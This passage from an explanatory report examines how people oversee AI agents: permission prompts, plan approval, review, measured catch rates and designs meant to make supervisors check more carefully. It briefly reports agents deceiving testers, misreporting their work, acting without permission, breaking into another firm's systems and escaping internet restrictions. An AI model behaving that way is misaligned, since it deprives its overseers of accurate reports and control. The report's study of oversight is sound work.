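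This assumes that reviewers catch and repair every error they see. If their catch rate were 30%, like that of the supervisor in the first section, they could review all 100 tasks and reach only 72. The company would miss its target however much review it paid for, and it might not notice the shortfall if it had assumed that reviewers were perfect.

### Legal risk, insurance and audit

Legal worries are more prominent in official statistics, though these cover AI in general rather than agents. In Eurostat's 2025 data, as reported by Bulgaria's chamber of commerce (BCCI), 70% of EU firms that had considered AI but weren't using it said they lacked the expertise. Unclear legal consequences came next, at 54%, followed by data protection at 53%. Only 18% said AI would not be useful to them. Destatis' *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025)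 gives similar German figures for 2024, with 71% for lack of knowledge and 58% for legal uncertainty.

These are shares of a small group, because only 11% of EU firms with ten or more workers had considered using AI. Most firms without AI had therefore not reached the point of considering legal risks. About 7.5% of all firms reported legal uncertainty, according to Euronews (2026).

Uncertainty about liability can stop a company from deploying an AI agent that would save it money. Suppose an agent saves a company $5 on each of 1,000 tasks, supervision costs $2,000, and the agent makes four harmful errors that supervision misses. If each error costs the company $500, it gains $1,000 overall. If a court makes it pay $1,000 for each error, it loses $1,000. A company that doesn't know which amount it would owe may delay deployment, even if the amount would be $500. If the law lets the company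 leave the losses with its customers, it may deploy an agent that does more harm than good.

Insurance could replace the uncertain loss with a known premium. But the insurer would need to estimate how many errors get through and what they cost, and a company that has never tested its agent can't supply those figures. Good logs would help, since an auditor could use them to work out what the agent did, what the supervisor saw and which of them made the mistake. The German table doesn't show how often insurance or audits determine whether a company accepts an autonomous system, because none of its eight reasons concerns either.

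Regulated firms must also satisfy their regulator. Industry participants have told the Bank of England that generative and agentic systems are straining traditional methods of validation and control (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). A bank can't easily reassure its regulator by citing human checks when its own industry says those checks are breaking down.

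### Asking, reporting and staying within scope

Everything the three parties need depends partly on how the agent behaves. The programmer can refuse a dangerous command only if the agent asks before running it. If the agent reports running tests that it didn't run, he has no reason to look for the fault, and any performance record based on its reports will be too favourable. If it uses unauthorised tools, it may cause harm somewhere the company can't undo it.

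Anthropic trains Claude to ask for clarification when a task is ambiguous. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that Claude can sometimes recognise when it is unsure, but Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't show Claude asks at the right moments. Users who get too many needless questions may switch to an agent that asks fewer.

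In September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because of failures in this kind of conduct. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story of 28 September, relays the company's reasons. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe.

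The model whose release OpenAI scrapped was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up when a task becomes difficult. For example, a persistent agent that lacks access to a file looks for another way in, possibly one that nobody has authorised.

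OpenAI made this decision before any customer could accept or reject the model, so the case shows what one developer required, not what users or the public would have tolerated. Outside pressure may also have played a part. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, although Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this was a different model. After these incidents, OpenAI had more to lose from another agent breaking its limits.

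Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in a model after they saw its errors, but users might not reject a model for faults they have trouble seeing. An agent that reports its mistakes honestly could therefore lose users to one that conceals them, at least until the concealed mistakes are discovered. A developer can detect the difference before release by comparing an agent's reports with what it did, but most users have only the reports.

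## Approving, watching and reviewing: the forms of human oversight

A programmer who doubts an agent's report can check its original plan, the commands it ran or the code it produced. The form of oversight determines whether the programmer sees these in time to prevent harm.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who use software agents at work. The developers described four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Permission prompts add a fifth, in which the user approves each action. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews also show only what people say they do, not how well it works.

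| Form | What the supervisor sees | How often they judge | Errors they can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Settings, before any work exists | Once per project, with later changes | Harm of a kind they foresaw |
| Approval of a plan | The intended steps | Once or a few times per task | Misunderstandings and bad methods |
| Approval of each action | One proposed command | Up to hundreds of times a day | Harm visible in a single command |
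| Watching, with power to interrupt | Actions as they happen | Continuously | Harm slower than their reaction |
| Review afterwards | The finished result, perhaps with a log | Once per task and after each revision | Harm that starts only when someone uses the result |

### Before the agent starts

Suppose the programmer asks the agent to delete the accounts of customers who haven't logged in for two years. He could give it a copy of the database instead of the live one, or block every command that deletes a whole table. The software enforces these limits, so they work as well on the hundredth command as on the first, however tired he is. But he has to foresee the danger. A block on deleting tables, for example, won't stop the agent from overwriting every customer's address with a blank.

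Some of the developers interviewed spent a long time on such settings, and one kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others kept the defaults. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked, partly because they relied mainly on the wording of each request. A request protects less than a setting because the agent may not follow it.

Researchers have only recently begun to compare forms of oversight. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so for agents that operate a computer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares rules that users write in advance with approval of each action. Among its first 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the task called for) than those who approved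 each action. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 40 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The study does suggest that how well a limit works depends on the user's ability to write it.

To get approval for a plan, the agent lists the steps it intends to take and waits. The programmer might notice that it will identify inactive customers from a record of website logins, which leaves out everyone who uses the phone app. He can correct the mistake before the agent has touched an account, and he makes one decision instead of dozens. Devin, a commercial coding agent, stops for approval of its plan and again when it proposes the finished change, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

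The developers put a lot of effort into plans, because a design is easier to change than code. They also split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. Their main difficulty was that they often couldn't tell in advance how much guidance an agent needed. An agent may not infer, as a colleague would, that the code has to be secure and easy to maintain.

An agent can still carry out a good plan badly. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers who assumed an agent would follow its plan checked the plan instead of the work. The programmer might approve a plan with the correct cut-off of two years and never learn that the agent's command used two months.

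### While the agent works

When each action needs approval, the programmer sees the command before it runs, including the two-month cut-off, and can refuse it. Approval, whether of a plan or an action, is the only form of oversight in which the agent has to stop and wait for a person. It is therefore the natural protection against irreversible harm, provided the agent asks before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if the agent asks after taking an irreversible step, the user has been notified but controls nothing.

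A prompt gives the programmer little context, though. A command that deletes everything in the current folder is harmless or disastrous depending on which folder that is, and an earlier command may have switched folders. The programmer can also only answer yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an alternative in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can let the user correct an action's details before it runs.

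The *Singapore Consensus* also describes approval of each action as "already showing strain". In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and those interviewed tended to supervise the agent less closely as they became more confident in it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests requiring approval only for risky actions, letting low-risk ones proceed and forbidding some altogether.

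A programmer can instead watch the agent run and stop it if something looks wrong. The agent doesn't wait for him, so he can prevent only the harm that happens after he has had time to notice and react. If the agent deletes accounts one at a time, he might stop it after ten, but if it deletes them all with a single command, he won't see the command until the accounts are gone.

The developers in the interviews rarely watched an agent in real time. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small, so the agent finished before watching seemed worthwhile. They did notice indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Steering the agent back on course often failed, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

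The agent's displayed reasoning is of limited help to someone watching. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that it could sound confident but be wrong about what the agent had done, and practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* often skipped it because there was too much to read. One thought that following it closely would turn a person who benefits from AI into someone who maintains it. The Claude Code data on interruptions suggest that experienced users may rely on watching more than beginners do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes testing whether people who rely on interrupting the agent read its permission prompts less closely.

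### After the agent finishes

Reviewing the agent's work afterwards gives the programmer the most to look at, but in the example it comes too late unless the company has a backup of the deleted accounts. In ordinary programming, it usually comes in time because faulty code does no harm until somebody runs it. The usefulness of a later review therefore depends on whether people can undo what the agent did. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as writing a draft instead of sending a message, or moving a file to a recycle bin instead of erasing it.

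The 17 developers discussed this form most. One read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter. Developers felt distant from code they hadn't written, and they had a great deal of it to review. When the agent fixed one fault, they felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else.

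They dealt with this by taking shortcuts. They skimmed summaries, trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know, and treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. One shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since checking everything would take up most of the time the agent saved, but the shortcuts can still miss errors.

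A change to software can pass the existing tests and still alter documented behaviour. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) constructed 500 such changes. One kind replaces a check for exactly matching answers with a looser comparison of meaning, so the program would still produce a score, but the score would measure something else.

Long tasks make an agent's choices harder to find. An agent analysing data might drop incomplete records, which is often reasonable but changes whom the results describe. The evidence of that choice may be scattered across many messages and files, and a reviewer who sees only a plausible final result has no particular reason to look for it.

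### What an approval rate can't show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex.

An approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer catches dangerous commands. Suppose that ten commands in 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99% of the total. One reviewer refuses all ten dangerous commands, along with 20 harmless ones she considers unnecessary. Another refuses 30 harmless commands and none of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of the commands, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second a catch rate of zero.

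The figure for plans is ambiguous too. A user might reject a plan because it is dangerous, because she would prefer another design, or because it made her realise she had left something out of her request. A plan also contains more choices to disagree with than a single command, so an equally careful user would probably reject more plans than commands. Still, people who object to 39% of plans must be reading many of them.

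Users' settings are better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to examine requests less closely as they accumulate. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. About 62% had at some point bypassed all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. These users evidently thought many of the prompts weren't worth answering. They may have been right about the ones they switched off, so the settings don't show the catch rate either.

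### Planting a dangerous command

To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous, and the simplest way is to plant one. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

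Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was about to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points either way, but it's less clear how far the figure applies to ordinary work. The testers were in a test environment rather than their own projects, and a mistake would not have harmed them. Programmers have more reason to read carefully when their own files are at stake. But people who know that someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual.

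Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans from 14 August 2026. The 89% is hard to judge because the announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the check blocked, or that the testers refused, in the experiment.

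The testers would have added little to the check. They refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If the testers had caught these commands at the same rate as the others, they would have refused about 16. Combining two forms of oversight helps less than their separate catch rates suggest when both tend to miss the same errors.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded these sessions and found serious harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, counting only harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have given the agent different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the shares among all sessions could be quite different if the systems flagged sessions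 in one mode more readily than in the other.

The company still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. A catch rate of 13.6% is weak support for that advice. It makes more sense if people read much more carefully when they know a change is dangerous, but the experiment didn't test that.

People can do better than 13.6%. In the experiment on user-written rules, participants who approved each action refused 142 of 238 overreaching actions (60%). But each participant faced seven such actions rather than one, and the visual search experiments showed that people find things more readily when they are common. The tasks and participants also differed, so the two studies give no basis for a general catch rate for permission prompts.

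Even a low catch rate may be worth having when the possible harm is large. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the programmer stops 13.6% of the dangerous ones, he answers about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous command he stops. At five seconds a prompt, that takes about ten hours. His company would pay for ten hours of his time to save its customer database, but not to save a temporary file he could recreate in a minute.

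### Finding errors in finished work

A supervisor who reviews a finished result has more time and more evidence than one who answers an approval prompt. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people use that time and evidence. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that the study's automatic checks missed in two, and had a visible defect in the other two, where the checks failed and a comment exposed the problem. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

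Participants easily identified the visible defects but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but much of this extra checking couldn't have exposed the defect. One task, for example, was to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example provided would not reveal this. A participant had to think of testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

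Participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in 35 cases, and they recognised it in 30 of them. Most of the failures therefore happened earlier, when participants didn't work out what to test. This fits the finding that advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. However, the sample included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

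The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, because participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. They fixed 28% in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Participants spent almost twice as long on a task when they fixed the defect, but some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so they are weak evidence that a single success can restore trust.

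*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

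A plan wouldn't have exposed the estimate, because the agent made the estimate only after failing to find the price. The researchers then tried several ways of presenting finished runs. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart of its steps seemed to encourage this. For the last study, the researchers built a display that listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using this display for four and the ordinary one for the other four.

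| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved time but hardly improved accuracy, and it made people more confident when they were wrong. Judging by the published averages, participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which they had rejected with the ordinary display. The study had 12 participants, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. But the display apparently helped people confirm what the agent had done without helping them spot its mistakes, and the green ticks beside the requirements may have added to their confidence.

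### Cars without drivers, and two missile systems

Designers of cars and weapons faced the same choices before AI agents existed. In 2012, Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, let employees use its cars for their motorway commutes. The employees soon stopped paying attention, even though they had agreed to watch the road and knew that a camera was recording them. One turned round to search the back seat at motorway speed. Google gave up on a car that would rely on its driver to take over and set out to build one that needed no driver.

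Google's decision not to rely on ordinary drivers as a safeguard meant that the car had to become much safer before the company could sell rides in it. A car with a human fallback can go on the road earlier, but its safety then depends on how many dangerous errors the driver catches. If designers expect drivers to catch 90% of these errors and drivers catch only half, five times as many get through as planned. Google could avoid this mistake by assuming that a passenger would catch none. It still used trained test drivers to supervise the cars during development.

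Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare two highly automated air-defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. They describe the Army's practice as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. They attribute the difference to organisational choices such as doctrine, training and certification, and conclude that organisations can use similar technology very differently.

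Patriot crews mostly watched the system work. After they shot down the two friendly aircraft in 2003, an Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic", Breaking Defense reports. A crew member's formal power to stop a launch does little good without time to work out that the system has made a mistake. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist, led the Army's efforts to improve vigilance after the accidents. He attributes them to a complex mix of human and machine failures, so more attentive crews would have addressed only part of the problem.

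Giving people a larger role did not prevent disaster on Aegis ships. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under the stress of battle reported that it was descending towards them. The captain relied on their reports when he decided to fire.

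## Ways to make supervisors check more carefully

A supervisor may not use the evidence available to her, as happened with the captain of the Vincennes. Designers and employers can slow her down, make the system's answers easier to check, or give her more reason to look for errors. Any of these measures may also lead her to reject more correct answers, take up her time, or make her less willing to use the system.

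### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that stops users from quickly accepting a suggestion and makes them think about the case. The radiologist's program, for example, could hide its suggestion until she has recorded her own reading, so that she has something to compare it with. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that someone who reads the machine's answer first is no longer an independent check on it.

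*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants. People saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In the first design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

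When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% with the comparison designs.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have gained less from the AI when it was right. The published averages imply that on the questions the AI got right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. If these rates held for a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

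The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. The benefit of forcing also depended on the measure. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the whole answer, including the substitute, people followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is the clearest experimental case of designs that increased scrutiny but reduced acceptance, though the reduction was small. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but neither difference was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues give more weight to the correlation they found between trusting and liking a system and doing worse when it was wrong.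 That correlation could arise even if the designs had no effect on anyone's opinion, because people who trust an AI are more likely to follow it.

Experts may react differently. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output along with the image, and others saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis when the AI's output differed from it. They were less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those cases. They took no longer than the others but found the AI less useful.

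In that experiment the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and those who saw its output from the start did marginally better than those who decided first. Deciding first protected their independence but didn't improve their diagnoses. A hospital might still want radiologists to decide first if it needs a second opinion that doesn't just repeat the first, but it shouldn't assume this will lead to fewer wrong diagnoses.

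### Later tests of forcing

Results since then have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had seen a hint of this difference. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

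Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions designed to make people think critically when reviewing an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. They divided 214 people into four groups. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of a plan, another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts after the assumption questions than after the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Reported workload was about the same in every group. Users found the what-if questions more helpful, even though the people who answered them accepted more faulty drafts than any other group.

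The paper's adjusted analysis is hard to interpret because two of its results are the reverse of the unadjusted ones. After adjustment, people who answered assumption questions had lower odds of a correct judgement than the control group (an odds ratio of 0.45), and drafts with errors appeared easier to judge than drafts without. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case the assumption questions did help.

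### When explanations help

An AI could instead explain its answer, so that the supervisor can spot faulty reasoning. But Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021, recounted in Lumbroso's *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, 2026). If explanations raise a supervisor's acceptance rate from 80% to 90% for correct and incorrect outputs alike, the share of errors she catches falls from 20% to 10%.

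Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom study each explanation. Instead, people form a general impression of the AI's competence, and the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression. A wrong answer can also come with an explanation that sounds as good as any other.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found an exception in five experiments in which 731 people worked with an AI to solve mazes. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes the underlying idea as weighing costs and benefits.

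Suppose an AI's answers are wrong one time in ten, doing the task by hand takes 10 minutes, and an uncaught error is as bad as losing an hour's work. Accepting every answer then loses the equivalent of 6 minutes per task on average. If a check takes 8 minutes and finds every error, checking every answer and redoing the wrong ones takes an average of 9 minutes per task, so a supervisor who wants to save effort will accept every answer unchecked. If an explanation cuts the check to 2 minutes, the average falls to 3 minutes and checking becomes the best choice.

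In general, if *e* is the error rate, *L* the cost of an uncaught error, *s* the cost of redoing the task and *v* the cost of a check, checking beats accepting when

*v* < *e*(*L* − *s*).

A check can be quicker than redoing the task and still not be worth making. In the example, redoing the task takes 10 minutes, but a check is worth making only if it takes less than 5, so the 8-minute check is not worthwhile.

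*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments that fit this account. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, which the researchers expected to make people think harder, reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In both tasks, people can probably check the full reasoning quickly, so leaving part of it out only makes checking harder.

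Other research suggests that an explanation's usefulness depends on what it contains. Lumbroso cites Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that showing people comparable examples helped them, but showing them which features had influenced the AI did not. He also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, and that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or noticed an inconsistency.

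A coding agent could follow the same principle. Suppose it reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The programmer can only take its word for that. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, the programmer can search for that reference in seconds. Lumbroso points out that the added reason may also be false, but then a check can expose it.

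### A test with parole decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a chart that showed how biased an AI supposedly was and which facts about a prisoner contributed to the bias. Forty-eight people without legal training decided whether to grant parole. They agreed with the AI's recommendations in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.305).

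By design, exactly half of the recommendations were right, so someone who ignored them would have agreed with about 50%. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the chart's effect on agreement that runs from a fall of 6.6 points to a rise of 2.1. The chart might therefore have removed most of the AI's influence or none of it. It also lowered the tool's score on a standard 100-point usability scale from 72.8 to 65.2.

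Daish and colleagues also report that the chart made decisions fairer, but chance alone could produce gaps of the size they found. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white prisoners was 26.6 points without AI, 16.7 with AI and 11.1 with AI and the chart. But participants judged eight prisoners in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and gaps are larger by chance when people judge fewer cases. The researchers had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers didn't matter, yet someone who was right 60% of the time for both groups would show average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points.

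### Warnings, displayed confidence and training

A supervisor who thinks errors are very rare has little reason to check. If she believes the AI in the earlier example is wrong only once in 50 answers, even a two-minute check will seem a waste of time. Employers can correct that belief by telling her how often the system fails.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings on people who classified fictional tissue samples as healthy or diseased with suggestions from an AI. The AI repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. In the first experiment, people who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than people who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. They also showed less of the AI's bias when they then classified 25 more samples without its help. In a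 second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias people acquired.

In a third experiment, people with the AI made more errors than people working alone, even after a warning. Warnings take only a few seconds, but people can forget or ignore them, as Skitka's students seem to have done.

A system can also display its confidence in each answer to show the supervisor which ones to check. One of Buçinca's comparison designs did this whenever the AI was unsure, and people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. Displayed confidence can help only if the AI tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Suppose ten of its 100 answers are wrong and it marks 20 as uncertain. If those 20 include eight of the wrong answers, a supervisor can catch up to 80% of the errors by checking only those 20. If they include only two, she would do just as well on average by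 checking 20 answers at random, and the marks may make her less careful with the other 80.

Seeing an aid fail may do more to make people check it than a warning would. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, though still not all of it. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it provides little evidence about how many wrong diagnoses such training would stop people from accepting.

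Showing trainees an AI's failures may lead them to distrust a good system. Vicente and Matute note that in some studies, people who see an AI fail early follow its advice less, but that they may also become too reluctant to use it, as Dietvorst's participants did. A training course that presents a year's failures in one afternoon should therefore also tell trainees how rare those failures are.

### Accountability

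Supervisors may also check more if they have to answer for the result. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the earlier example, if the supervisor's own stake doubled the loss from an uncaught error to two hours' work, even the 8-minute check would be worth doing.

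What supervisors are held accountable for can affect how they check. If an employer punishes missed errors and ignores needless rejections, a supervisor is safest rejecting whatever she is unsure about. If it measures her by the number of cases she completes, it gives her a reason not to check. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and rewarding good oversight. Accountability can't help a supervisor who has no time to check or who, like many of the programmers who missed silent defects, doesn't know what to look for.

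### Planting known errors in everyday work

Researchers have planted dangerous commands to measure how often people catch them, and employers can do the same routinely. In airport baggage screening, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then reports whether the screener noticed them. This makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback on misses they would otherwise never learn about, and lets managers see who needs help.

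Suppose the programmer answers 200 permission prompts a day and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. He will see a dangerous command about once a week. If his company adds two fake dangerous commands a day, the rate rises to about eleven in 1,000, counting the fakes. After 20 working days, the company can judge him on 40 results instead of about four. If he stops 20 of the 40, his catch rate for such commands is probably between 35% and 65%.

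The extra dangerous commands may not make the supervisor much more attentive, because even with them, dangerous commands would be about as common as the rare tools that people often missed in Wolfe's visual search experiment. The feedback after each miss might help more. He will probably also refuse more harmless commands, since he will expect more dangerous ones.

Planted errors can also make a supervisor look better than she is. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a supervisor misses the AI's own errors with how often she misses errors planted independently of the AI. The two rates can differ because some tasks are hard for both the AI and the supervisor. Suppose half of an AI's tasks are easy and half are hard. The AI makes errors in 2% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones, and the supervisor misses 10% of the errors in easy tasks and 70% of those in hard ones. If the company plants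 errors evenly across all tasks, she will miss 40% of them. But 90% of the AI's own errors are in hard tasks, so she will miss 64% of the AI's errors overall.

Ghanem's ratio is 64/40, or 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that planted errors accurately show how well supervisors catch real ones. To calculate the ratio, a company needs to find some of the real errors its supervisors missed, for example by having a second person recheck a random sample.

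### Proposals for supervising AI agents

Drawing on earlier research, Mitchell and colleagues propose many other measures for people who supervise AI agents, but do not test them. Some resemble measures that others have tested, such as recording one's own view first or answering a question like "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at a critical moment. They also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work so that the user can review related changes together, and having software check whatever doesn't require human judgement.

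Other proposals concern staffing. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, split long jobs among several supervisors and have everyone regularly do the work without AI. They could also have someone other than the user act as supervisor, so that the person who approves an action doesn't gain from approving it. The programmer does gain, because he wants the task finished. Many of these measures should keep working when a supervisor is too tired to notice that her judgement has got worse, which is an advantage over measures that rely on her thinking harder.

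Using a separate supervisor or changing supervisors halfway through a task has drawbacks that an experiment would need to account for. A separate supervisor has no stake in the task but knows less about it. Someone who takes over halfway through has to find out what the agent has done so far.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the supervisors. If a supervisor's review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or doesn't rise when the agent's actions get more complex, the supervisor may have stopped paying attention. An employer could then offer a break or more training. But this is workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge performance. The measurements may then no longer reflect attention, since a supervisor can look thorough by leaving the review window open.

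### Matching the measure to the work

The table combines experimental results with effects that seem likely but that the experiments above did not establish, which it marks with "may".

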